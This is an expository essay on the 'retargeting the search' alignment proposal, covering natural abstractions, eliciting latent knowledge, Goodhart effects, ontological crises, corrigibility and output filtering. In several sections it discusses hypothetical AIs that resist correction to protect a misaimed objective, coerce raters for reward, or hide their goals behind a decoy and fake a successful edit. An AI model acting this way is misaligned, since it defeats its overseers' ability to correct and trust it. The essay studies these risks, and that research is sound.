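Another test is to teach a model something new and see whether the model integrates it with the rest of its knowledge. The researchers who trained models on cities did this by adding new cities through further training. Training on some tasks, which they call divergent, harmed the integration of the new cities into the model's existing map and made the model generalize worse. This happened even though the model had already trained on all the tasks and had a good map of the original cities.

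A retargeted AI would face the same difficulty whenever it learned about something new. If it learned about a new kind of medical treatment, for example, it might predict the treatment's effects accurately without connecting them to the concept of consent in its target slot. The planner could then overlook whether the patient had agreed to the treatment.

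## Pointing at human values

The convergence experiments mostly tested concepts of boards, cities, molecules and objects in photographs. Even if networks reliably learn the concepts people use for these, "human values" could be an exception, because people use the phrase for several different things, and an AI could have a clear concept of each.

### Several concepts with one name

Suppose Ruth has an AI that organizes her free time. She tells everyone she wants to learn the piano, but most nights she watches quiz shows. Each month she rates a summary of what the AI has arranged, and she gives the highest ratings to summaries with cheerful photographs. If she thought carefully for a few weeks, she would conclude that she wants to make peace with her sister. She also cares whether her sister is well, although they haven't spoken for years and she may never find out.

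| Concept the planner aims at | Plan it would rank first |
|---|---|
| What Ruth says she values | Piano lessons |
| What her choices reveal | More quiz shows |
| What she approves when asked | Summaries with better photographs |
| What she would endorse on reflection | A visit to her sister |
| What she values, whether or not she ever learns of it | Help for her sister, even in secret |
| What she intends by "find me something for tonight" | A pleasant evening out |
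| What a human assistant would do (human mimicry) | A few phone calls and a theater booking |

On many evenings several of these concepts would lead to the same recommendation, so engineers who tested the AI on ordinary requests could not tell which one they had connected to the planner. Ruth's case also suggests that her values are not a natural latent over her words and actions, because an observer would infer different values from her words alone than from her actions alone.

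Commenters under Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) disagreed about how much this matters. One said that what people optimize for differs greatly from what they proclaim, and that this is a key reason why "value alignment" is incoherent. Another replied that a system that predicts people well would have a concept for each, because people's descriptions of themselves affect what they do. It would also have a concept of what people would value after more thought, because knowing what someone is trying to describe makes it easier to predict their clumsy account of their ideals, just as knowing the right answer to a math problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. The first commenter accepted that a superintelligence would understand all this, but doubted that any of these sets of values would still give sensible answers far from ordinary circumstances.

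*The AI is the model* goes further and denies that there is a single true utility function to extract from people. Its author had once hoped to find something purely about preferences that could be plugged into an AI, with the AI doing the planning separately. Retargeting needs something very similar. Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behavior alone cannot separate preferences from planning is one reason for doubt. But the proposal doesn't depend on there being only one such object. If an AI had all seven of Ruth's concepts and each was perfectly natural, the engineers would still have to choose one and make sure that they had found it rather than a similar one.

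In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth guessed that user intention and human mimicry are easier targets than human values. He gave no reasons, but some are easy to supply. Training repeatedly tests an assistant's grasp of what users mean, while nothing comparable tests its grasp of everything people care about. An intention usually concerns one person and one request, and the assistant can ask if it is unsure. Human mimicry only requires predicting what a person would do, so engineers aiming for it would not have to identify anyone's values.

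### The pointers problem

If the engineers decide to aim at what Ruth values, they have to work out what her values refer to. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the claim that a person's values are a function of latent variables in that person's own world model. That model may be wrong, but Ruth wants her sister to be well in the real world, and merely believing it would not satisfy her. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to think that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do.

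In the planning formula, the person's objective *U* takes outcomes described in the person's concepts, while the AI's world model *M* predicts outcomes in its own. Something has to translate between them. If *φ* is that translation, the planner should

choose the plan *p* that maximizes *U*(*φ*(*M*(*s*, *p*)))

The pointers problem is to determine which of a person's concepts can be translated into an AI's world model, and what the right translation is. According to Wentworth, an AI that plans with the person's model will make worse predictions, but if it plans with its own model, the person's concepts may be undefined there.

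Asking people what they think of the results doesn't help much. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country, but the person doesn't notice it and ranks that world as high as the others. If some of the pictures come from news reports of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead requires them to predict what those actions will lead to, and they may lack the concepts to understand some actions. Wentworth points out that a premodern person might have had no concept of genetic engineering.

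An AI can't recover everything people value from their choices, even if they choose perfectly. Wentworth values the happiness of people he will never meet and whose lives his choices don't affect, so nothing he does reveals how much he values it. He names pure human mimicry as the one major exception to the pointers problem, though mimicry has other difficulties, mostly caused by the shortcomings of people and especially of groups.

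Retargeting avoids part of the problem. If the AI has already learned a concept of what people value, engineers do not have to translate human values into the AI's terms and only have to find the concept. Wentworth thinks this works for concepts like "tree", because trees form a real pattern that even an alien could discover and use for predictions. An AI that reads English would presumably also know a great deal about what people mean by "value", so nobody would have to explain what the word refers to in ordinary cases.

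The AI's concept of human values may still be blurry, because systems learn concepts only as precisely as their training requires. In 2024 another researcher described what could go wrong, calling it the pointer resolution problem. An 18th-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask a modern visitor whether animals have souls. A literal answer would not help. The visitor has to guess that the question is about something like the capacity to suffer, a concept the altruist doesn't clearly have. Similarly, a planner aimed at a vague concept of human values might do the right things for a while. But once the AI learned finer concepts, several of them would fit the old one about equally well, and nothing in the original target would determine which should replace it. One suggested remedy is to retarget at every step of training, so that the AI's concepts become more precise around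 the target, but this requires engineers to specify the target well themselves.

### The concept that copies human judgment

Engineers usually need human-labeled examples to find a concept inside an AI. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show how these labels can lead engineers to the wrong concept. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts. The AI's predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a planner searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

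The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't have predicted the video so accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a "reporter", an added part that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator works from what the predictor represents about the vault. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator would turn that into "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Both answer every training question correctly, so they have the same training loss. If people made mistakes in their answers,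 the simulator would score better, because it copies the mistakes. If tampering were too clever for people to notice, the translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the simulator would report that it is safe.

The translator is a good *φ* and the simulator is a bad one. For values, "what Ruth values" corresponds to the translator and "what Ruth approves when asked" to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which one training would find, since they want a method that works even in the worst case. Byrnes argues that an AI would often learn the bad concept first. He expects it to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught immediately changes how the other person behaves, and he sees no reason to think the honest version is simpler.

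Engineers with the tools that Wentworth assumes could change what the predictor represents about the diamond while keeping the predicted video the same. The change would affect a concept that tracks the diamond but not one that tracks human judgment. This test is clear for a diamond, but to run it for human values, the engineers would first have to know what to change.

### Whether an AI's concepts would match ours

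In a 2024 post, Wentworth tries to identify the main source of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects an AI to think in concepts alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth writes that if he believed this too, he would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable. In that case, no target that people can describe would translate faithfully into the AI's concepts, and any goal the engineers installed would diverge from the intended one under enough optimization. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right at about 10% to 20%.

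Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects the mismatch to be more uneven. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because any good predictor of the natural world has to model them. He expects less agreement about actions and what they make possible, and least about concepts he calls reflective, whose boundaries depend on the internal workings of whoever uses them. One example is "easy to understand". An AI that has nothing like effort might lack this concept, although Yudkowsky thinks it is general enough that a match would not surprise him. He considers corrigibility and human values heavily reflective. Another commenter listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not.

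Other commenters replied that human values depend on what goes on inside people, but so does almost everything people do, so an AI that predicts people has to model it. Another reply was that people could observe an intelligent alien species and learn what it finds easy to understand, even if they didn't find the same things easy. Another commenter pointed out that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not read our science books, so it would have to rediscover science from the beginning. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that current AIs need to grasp concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty at a very early stage. This makes it more likely that these concepts will shape what the AIs aim at, though a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it.

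These replies make it hard to believe that an AI trained on human writing would have no concept of human values. But their reason is that such a concept helps predict people, and the most useful concept for that is often one of what people will say, choose or approve, which is the human simulator again. An AI could still have an excellent concept of how people use the word "good" but only a rough concept of what they are trying to refer to, which is a weaker version of Yudkowsky's worry.

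Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can robustly point an AI in any intended direction, even if the AI has the right concept. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect training to do this either, and gave retargeting the search as an example of a method he hopes will.

### From a detector to an objective

The proposal also requires the concept to be in a form the planner can use. Suppose engineers find a feature in a language model that is active whenever a text concerns human flourishing. It is active for a memoir of a happy marriage, a philosophy lecture on the good life, and a report on a famine that ruined a region. Because the feature detects the topic of flourishing, a planner that maximized it would favor futures full of discussion about flourishing, including discussion of its absence.

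It would be better to find a part of the AI that judges whether a described outcome is an example of flourishing. However, its output would measure its confidence that the outcome is flourishing, not the amount of flourishing. Suppose one plan would rid a poor city of malaria through a messy, contentious public health campaign, and the classifier is 93% confident that the result is flourishing. Another plan would give twelve people a sunny picnic, and the classifier is 99% confident. A planner that maximized confidence would choose the picnic.

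When the results of plans are uncertain, a planner needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, because even a correct ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between plans. Suppose the AI ranks a cure above some relief and some relief above no improvement. One plan is certain to bring some relief, and another has an even chance of a cure or no improvement. If no improvement is worth 0 and a cure is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average. The gamble is then the better plan if some relief is worth 0.3 and the worse plan if it is worth 0.9, although the ranking is the same in both cases.

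To turn a concept into an objective, then, engineers would need a function with these properties:

1. It takes as input the outcomes that the planner predicts, rather than text about them.
2. It gives a quantity whose differences mean something, so that the planner can weigh risks.
3. It combines the effects on different people and at different times into one number.
4. It depends on what happens in the prediction, even where nobody would notice.
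5. The planner can compute it for every plan that it considers.

The concept of flourishing may give little guidance on the third point. People can agree on which lives are going well and still disagree about whether to improve one life a lot or a thousand lives slightly.

Engineers could try to build the function from judgments that the AI already makes. A language model can compare two described outcomes when asked, and engineers could fit a score to thousands of such comparisons. They would then be aiming at the model's answers, which might be predictions of what people would say. This is part of what Wentworth calls writing the target in the AI's concept-language, and it looks harder than he suggests.

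For some requests, the user's intention is a better search target than human values. "Book the 9:40 train" separates outcomes by whether the ticket is booked, and the planner needs little more. But to "make the town a better place to live," the planner needs the full list of human values.

### What selection does to errors

Any score that engineers build will contain errors. The 2ε limit on the planner's loss holds only if no error is larger than ε. Usually the errors vary from plan to plan, and the loss then depends on how many plans the planner compares and how the errors are distributed.

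Suppose a planner scores each plan by its true value plus an error, where the two are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest score among 1,000 plans is on average 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the highest score, 2.29, is true value and half is error. Without the error, the planner would choose a plan with an average true value of 3.24. The error reduces that by about 29%, but the chosen plan is still far better on average than a random one, which has an average true value of 0, and it improves as the planner compares more plans.

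Now suppose extreme errors are more common. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, about 3 plans in 100 have an error above 10, which practically never happens with normal errors. The highest-scoring plan then almost always has an enormous error. With 1,000 plans, it typically scores over 400, and its average true value is about 0.006. For a large number of plans, *n*, its average true value is roughly 2π/*n*, so the planner does worse as it considers more plans.

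| Plans compared | True value of the best plan | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.000006 |

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that one can optimize as hard as possible when errors are light-tailed, but not when they are heavy-tailed. A planner with heavy-tailed errors could do better by choosing at random among the top tenth of its plans. In the example, the chosen plan would have an average true value of about a third, however many plans there are.

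The kind of error a learned concept has is an empirical question. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied it for reward models, which learn from human feedback to score a language model's answers. Developers usually penalize the language model for straying far from its original behavior, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty works if the errors have light tails. If the errors have heavy tails, some models can get arbitrarily high reward without being more useful than the original. The errors in the existing reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, but they warn that heavy tails are common in real applications, so future sources of reward may have them.

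This evidence is about reward models, not concepts inside an AI. The example also assumes that errors are independent of true value, which may not hold if a planner finds plans that exploit errors in the score, much as optimized images fooled the classifiers. For both reasons, it is risky to judge whether a concept is suitable from its average accuracy.

### When the AI's concepts change

Even an accurate objective could stop working once the system that uses it learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. This goal depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. The agent can't plan until it has worked out what its goal means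 in the new model.

An agent could avoid this by defining its goal in terms of its sensor readings, since the set of possible readings doesn't change. De Blanc rejects that solution because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on its readings might tamper with its sensors.

He proposes a translation instead. The agent builds a map *φ* from the states of the new model to those of the old one, using only how the states behave and not what anyone calls them. It tries to make each model predict as well as possible what the other predicts, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent will see. The value of a new state *t* is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

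*U*ₙₑw(*t*) = Σₛ *φ*(*s*, *t*) *U*ₒₗd(*s*)

Here *φ*(*s*, *t*) is the probability that *t* corresponds to the old state *s*.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square corresponded to each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about a half. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

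The same map gives a less satisfying result for a goal in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third square, the translated goal would give 1 to the new fourth square and about 0.5 to the new third, so the agent would go to the fourth. That answer is neither right nor wrong, because the original goal could mean either "third from the left" or "next to the right end". Most human goals are closer to this ambiguous case than to the goal of reaching the end of the corridor.

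de Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it isn't practical for large models. It also requires the old and new models side by side. An AI that learns gradually may never have two complete models to compare, so the meaning of its target could drift a little at a time. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. People have done so many times, as when they stopped believing in souls or spirits but went on caring about whatever they had associated with them.

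### Fixing the goal too early or too late

Steven Byrnes, who also proposed setting an AI's goals by hand, has since become more pessimistic about the idea. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he considers a future AI with two learning processes that run all the time. One improves the AI's knowledge of the world and finds plans. The other adjusts the AI's goals to match a reward function, such as one based on human feedback. The longer the second process runs, the better the goals fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, the AI may come to favor kidnapping people's families to force them to give good ratings.

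The obvious remedy is to stop adjusting the goals or to limit the adjustments. Byrnes treats Wentworth's proposal as an extreme version of this strategy. Engineers install a concept such as "human flourishing" as a very strong goal, then make sure that further adjustments can neither weaken it nor make any other goal as strong. If the adjustments continued without limits, the reward function would gradually pull the AI away from the installed goal.

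Byrnes describes a concept as a fuzzy bundle of associations that changes as the AI learns, so the concept behind a goal will change even if engineers keep the goal itself fixed. A new plan might also fit some associations of corrigibility very well and others badly. Byrnes's example is helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist to lose their faith. He expects stranger cases once an AI can consider new technologies. Engineers can't avoid these cases by choosing a natural concept, because the natural concepts of the future may depend on which technologies the AI decides to deploy.

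How an AI would handle such a case depends on its design. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every unfamiliar plan and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that it is indifferent to.

He also tries to explain why this danger is easy to miss. When asked whether an unusual situation is an example of human flourishing, a person thinks about it from several angles and notices whether it seems good. Because "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good", the person always feels that it extends correctly to new cases. An AI that compares the situation with its stored concept of flourishing has no access to the person's sense of what is good, and may make mistakes that seem blatant to us.

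One reader replied that it is unclear why an AI couldn't think the matter over as people do, since models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions they acquired from somewhere. The reader added that much of human morality also comes from culture and argument, not instinct. For example, people lived alongside slavery for most of history without objecting, and few had the ideas behind utilitarianism before the 18th century. Byrnes had anticipated part of this argument. He thinks the odd scenarios people put to language models are not really unfamiliar to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Today's world, by contrast, would have been truly unfamiliar to an ancient Egyptian.

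The reader seems right about what a language model can do, but the point seems less decisive for retargeting. If the engineers aim the planner at the model's current concept of flourishing, the model's ability to reflect may never affect the objective. If they instead aim it at whatever careful reflection would conclude, the planner has to carry out that reflection, or approximate it well, for every plan it compares.

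Byrnes also considers whether engineers could find a concept too precise to go wrong. It would have to be precise in any future the AI could bring about, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful enough to help society withstand other, dangerous AIs. He knows of no concept that meets all three conditions, though he does not think looking for one is obviously doomed. He acknowledges that people disagree about how bad the results would be if the concept were slightly wrong. Some expect extinction, and others expect a future that is good but not as good as it could have been. Byrnes tends towards the gloomier view, but calls this "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it."

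### Targets that fail gracefully

To address these difficulties, Wentworth wanted a target that would leave the AI somewhat correctable if the engineers got the target slightly wrong. In the selection example, the planner carried out its winning plan regardless of the results. If people could stop the plan after seeing its first effects, a plan with a huge error would do little harm, and the engineers could adjust the score before trying again. The score could then be quite inaccurate about what is good, as long as the AI reliably let people intervene.

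In "Corrigibility as a Singular Target", Potham and Harms (2025) propose making an AI's only goal to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Many alignment researchers worry that an AI with almost any goal will resist being shut down, since it can't achieve the goal if it is off. An AI built to this proposal would protect itself only to keep the designated people in control. Engineers would not have to specify human values, since people would keep supplying them.

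But corrigibility is also hard to translate into an AI's ontology. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that the concept depends on a distinction between advising people and manipulating them. An AI isn't corrigible if it disables its off switch or talks its overseers out of wanting to press it. Yet people's goals are partly unsettled, and any conversation may change them. Byrnes thinks we tell advice from manipulation by asking whether a decision came from the person's own free will or somebody else's, and that we imagine free will as a cause that has no cause itself. An AI that could trace a decision back to upbringing, hunger and last night's conversation would find no such cause, so the better it understood people, the less sense the distinction would make to it.

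He looked for a more exact definition and did not find one that works. Harms suggests, only as a stopgap, penalizing an AI for changing people's values in any way, even for the better. Byrnes objects that a plain fact can change what someone wants. Another proposal is to build an AI that provides information but is indifferent to what people conclude from it. Byrnes doubts that such an AI could explain anything difficult, because a good teacher has to care whether the student understands.

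One possible reply compares agency to temperature. An observer who could track every particle in a gas would not need the concept of temperature, but it is still a good concept for everyone else. Agency might likewise be a concept for observers who can predict where someone will end up but not how they will get there. Byrnes accepts that this could give a rigorous definition of agency, but says it would not exclude manipulation. If an AI brainwashed someone into wanting paperclips, and the person then pursued them with great ingenuity, the person would still count as an agent.

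His argument applies most strongly to an AI that can predict people in detail. Wentworth's proposal is for moderately intelligent systems, which might predict their overseers only roughly, as people predict each other. For such systems, the everyday concept of manipulation might work well enough as part of a target, as long as the engineers replaced it before the systems became much more capable.

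## What happens when an assumption fails

Engineers may not learn that one of the proposal's assumptions is false until they have edited the system. The edit's effect and the chance that anyone notices the problem depend on which assumption failed.

Suppose a city trains an AI to keep its buses on time, and engineers later want it to aim at getting passengers to their destinations. The table gives the likely results, inferred from how such a system would work.

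| What is wrong | What the edit does | Would anyone notice? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has no reusable planner | Nothing, or it damages the AI's skill | Yes, soon | Retraining, or filtering the outputs |
| It has a planner, but with a compiled objective | It redirects the AI partly | Perhaps not in short tests | Retraining, or a new planner that uses the old world model |
| It has a slot, but no fitting concept | Nothing useful, unless engineers settle for a near match | Yes, if they check the concept | A simpler target, or more training |
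| It has all three, but the concept is slightly wrong | The AI competently pursues the wrong thing | Perhaps too late | Correcting the target, if the AI lets them |

### No planner, or a planner with its goal built in

The bus AI might have learned only rules, such as holding a bus that is early and skipping stops when a bus is late. Engineers with excellent tools would find no planner and stop there. With weaker tools, they might mistake another part for the objective, such as the one that tracks how late each bus is. If they overwrote it, the AI would apply its rules to the wrong buses and the service would get worse, though the damage would at least be easy to see. Most edits researchers have tried on trained agents also seem to have changed a belief or a reflex rather than an objective.

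A compiled objective is harder to detect. Suppose the AI does plan, but it only generates plans that reduce delays. After the edit, it picks whichever of those plans is best for passengers, so it might hold a bus at an interchange when it would once have skipped three stops. Passengers would be slightly better off, and a short test would look like a success. But the AI would never consider adding a bus late in the evening, because that wouldn't reduce delays.

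Commenters under *The Plan − 2025 Update* disagreed about how long such a redirection could last in a person. One argued that a person's values consist of many drives, habits and principles, which only have meaning within that person's mind, so changing them to something precise would be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. Another replied that people can imagine having completely different goals and make plans for them that aren't much worse than their usual plans. An edit might start that kind of thinking and keep it from stopping.

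The first commenter accepted that this could work for ten minutes, but not that it could work for decades. The commenter imagined a clever person alone on an island for 50 years, with plenty of supplies, whom someone has edited to work on one open problem in number theory. To make progress, this person has to be free to ask which questions are worth studying. But that freedom would also lead them to ask why they are working on this problem at all, and an edit that blocked that question would probably damage the thinking the mathematics needs. After a few hours' thought, the commenter became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, if one could accept about a tenth of the person's full effort.

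If this is also true of AIs, an edit could pass every ten-minute test and still wear off within a day. Rohin Shah mentioned another option under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which is to extract the planner and use it as a problem-solving tool. Engineers would then have to tune its heuristics by hand, unless they were lucky and could also cleanly extract the part that designs them.

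### No fitting concept, or one that is slightly wrong

Suppose the bus AI has a planner and a slot, and predicts where every bus will be at every minute. It has never had to predict where passengers want to go, so the engineers have nothing suitable to put in the slot. They could choose a target that the AI does represent, or train it further until it learns about passengers' journeys. They might also be tempted to use the nearest available concept, such as the number of tickets scanned.

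Suppose a direct bus route carries 100 people from the hospital to the station. If the AI splits it at the market square, everyone has to change buses and scan a ticket twice. When 30 people give up and drive, the other 70 produce 140 scans. A planner whose target counts scans therefore prefers the split route, although fewer people arrive by bus and all of them arrive later. A slightly wrong concept is more dangerous than a missing planner because the edit still works technically and leaves the AI's predictions and skill intact.

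Passengers would complain, and the city would notice, but it is less certain that the city could then correct the AI. A comment under *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, a post by Steven Byrnes, explains how a badly aimed value can lead an agent to resist correction. Someone who loves the moon but knows it only as a white circle overhead would be content to guard a paper circle taped to the ceiling. If a friend explains that the real moon is a distant rock, the moon-lover judges this advice by their current values, under which the paper counts as the moon. They can easily protect the paper but can hardly protect the rock, so they would rather keep the values they have.

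The commenter thinks people do this all the time. For example, someone who values harmony among friends may avoid every disagreement, and then find it very hard to hear that this makes harmony less likely. The bus AI could reach the same conclusion by arithmetic. If engineers replaced its objective with one about arrivals, the route would go back to 100 scans. Under its present objective, the correction loses 40 scans, so any plan that prevents the correction scores higher. The AI would act on this only if its world model included the engineers and their intentions. A bus scheduler's probably would not, but a more general system's would.

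### Retraining and building the slot by design

Engineers who can detect a system's goal but cannot replace it could retrain the system from scratch. A commenter under Wentworth's original post suggested changing the training setup, starting over, and repeating this until the tools detect the intended goal. They might not need to finish each run. If the goal settles after a tenth of the training, ten attempts stopped at that point take about as much training as one full run. Starting over also seems safer than training the same system further, since in Brown and Young's maze experiments the values from the first round of training survived the second.

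The detector is the weak point. If 1 training run in 100 produces the intended goal, and the detector approves every such run but also 5% of the others, then out of 10,000 runs it would approve 100 good systems and 495 bad ones. Only about one in six approved systems would have the right goal. If half of all runs produced the intended goal, about 95% of approved systems would have it. So the method works best when training already produces the intended goal often.

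Another approach is to build the slot deliberately. Byrnes's 2023 plan is for a future AI that learns roughly as he thinks the brain does, with one part that produces thoughts and another that gives each thought a value. Engineers would find the activations for "human flourishing" and set their value very high. Byrnes compares this to hearing from someone you greatly admire that the moon is wonderful. You might start gazing at it, collect moon-themed cards, and be horrified by a plan to blow it up.

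This approach doesn't assume that training will produce a planner with a slot, because programmers supply both. The AI may still lack competence. If flourishing has a value of 100 and everything else has 0, the thought of recharging the battery has no value unless the AI also thinks of how charging will help people flourish. An AI that could reason everything through would manage, but a real one needs to store values for useful steps. Byrnes suggested letting the old values fade while the AI learns new ones for whatever serves flourishing. The AI might then come to prefer the useful steps to the goal because they would have their own values, though he hoped these would stay smaller than the goal's.

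Byrnes claimed only that he had no strong reason to believe the plan wouldn't lead to a good future. By December 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, he thought it had severe and possibly unsolvable issues. He disliked how it clashes with continuous learning and new situations, and he was uneasy about creating a motivation system unlike any that has ever existed. His alternative is to write a reward function inspired by human social instincts, which would give rise to the AI's desires. He thinks this also has severe issues. Human instincts may only work well in agents that run at human speed, in a society where nobody has too much power.

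Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, pointed out in 2024 that Byrnes's plan and Wentworth's resemble giving a language-model agent its goal in words. In each case, the system learns its concepts by any method that works, and people then choose the goal from among them. The usual alternative is to reward examples of good behavior and hope that the right goal forms. Herd compares the two approaches to two ways of teaching an alien about kindness. You could show it many kind acts and hope it doesn't conclude that you mean charity, or you could read its mind and say "that!" when it thinks of kindness.

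People can still choose goals this way when they can't find a slot among the activations, because a prompt can serve as an imperfect one. This method does not solve the problem of a slightly wrong concept. Herd expects the meaning of any learned goal to shift as the system keeps learning. He therefore prefers a target like "do what I mean, and check with me", which is simpler than human flourishing and lets people make corrections.

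### Reading the world model or filtering the outputs

Thane Ruthenis would leave the AI's goals alone. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he supposes that engineers can read and edit everything an AI knows but nothing about its plans or values. He thinks this is easier than full interpretability because many parts of the AI have to look things up in the world model, so the concepts in it should share a format. Engineers who worked out that format could read all the concepts at once. Nothing forces the AI's habits and values into a common format, so engineers would have to decode those one by one.

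Such engineers could train the AI further with a reward that depends on variables in its world model, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault, instead of on what a camera shows. They could discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it, which would not inherit any goals from the old one. They could also write a planner by hand. If these options failed, they could study the model for new ideas. An extracted world model stops learning, however, so engineers who wanted it to improve would have to add a way for it to keep learning.

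Ruthenis himself discusses some evidence that current systems lack a single, consistently organized world model. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model talked about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention it when the conversation was about Rome. He expects more capable systems to be better organized because their tasks affect each other. For example, an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them can use the argument to predict their next move only if it keeps what it knows about the person in one place.

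Results from small systems are more encouraging. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* examined two very different learned simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong. In both, simple probes could read object positions and the score from the activations, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the predictions accordingly. But reading a ball's position is much easier than reading what passengers want, and Ruthenis's method can't help if the AI never learned the concept.

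He later proposed creating a world model with no agent on top of it. In *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, he notes that producing a useful model would take very strong optimization, and that the optimizing process might itself develop dangerous goals. He is cautiously optimistic, but says he might cut the project back if this proves harder than he expects.

The least ambitious method is to watch for certain concepts and discard suspicious outputs. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* describes a hypothetical warning light that comes on whenever a language model is simulating a supervillain. The light is no cause for alarm if the user asked for a superhero comic, but if the user asked for help with a disarmament conference, the system discards the text and starts again. The detector has to catch nearly every real case, but some false alarms are acceptable.

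A filter like this doesn't need a planner, a slot or a natural concept of human values, so it can still be used in all four cases. But someone has to decide what each warning means, and if a person watches everything, the AI can't do work that is supposed to be cheaper or faster than a person's. The filter also covers only what shows up while the model produces each piece of text, so it can miss a harmful plan that other software assembles from many harmless pieces.

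Filtering also requires less of the tools than steering does. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an interpretability researcher says nobody has yet established a setting where steering is a good idea. The researcher's best guess at such a setting is a prompt with perhaps a thousand instructions, where steering could replace some of them.

### Imperfect tools and hidden goals

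Wentworth assumes that engineers will have tools that reveal what is in a system, but one reader of his post objected that a deceptive AI would try to obscure its goals, so the tools would have to be impossible to trick. In principle this shouldn't matter, because retargeting discards the old goal whatever it was, but engineers still have to find the slot that holds it. A system that understood their method could let them edit a decoy and then behave as if the edit had worked.

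Another reader thought it might help to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, although this would be very expensive. Engineers could then see a goal as soon as it formed, before the system could hide it. But at that stage the system might not yet have a concept worth installing as the target of its search.

Good behavior would not show that a system's motives are good. A participant in the thread under Byrnes's plan pointed out that a story about a kind character and a story about a villain pretending to be kind can be word-for-word the same until page 72. Another participant thought kind behavior might still help, because a system that acts kindly for long enough could take steps to stay kind, such as helping to prepare its own next training data. The first replied that if the system is only waiting for its chance, its behavior will reveal the motive only once it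 is too late to respond.

Byrnes describes a related difficulty he calls the first-person problem. To find the concept of human flourishing, engineers can show the AI videos of people talking about it and record which activations respond. But to find "I am being corrigible and helpful", they have to record activations while the AI sincerely is corrigible and helpful, which they can't tell from its actions. This concept may therefore be one of the hardest to locate, although targeting it would make mistakes easiest to correct.

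### Wentworth's two consolations

One consolation Wentworth offered is that if his assumptions fail, many rival schemes would probably suffer too. For instance, if AIs don't form natural concepts, interpretability could fail, and those schemes work better when interpretability is better.

Shah gave two reasons for preferring the rivals anyway. They don't need the system to contain a retargetable planner, and he thinks it probably won't contain one. They also "degrade gracefully with worse interpretability tools". His example is debate, in which two AIs argue against each other and a person judges. Even if the debaters can make credible claims only about whether particular neurons are active, one can point out that its opponent is thinking about synthesizing pathogens. Shah thinks retargeting can't use such weak information.

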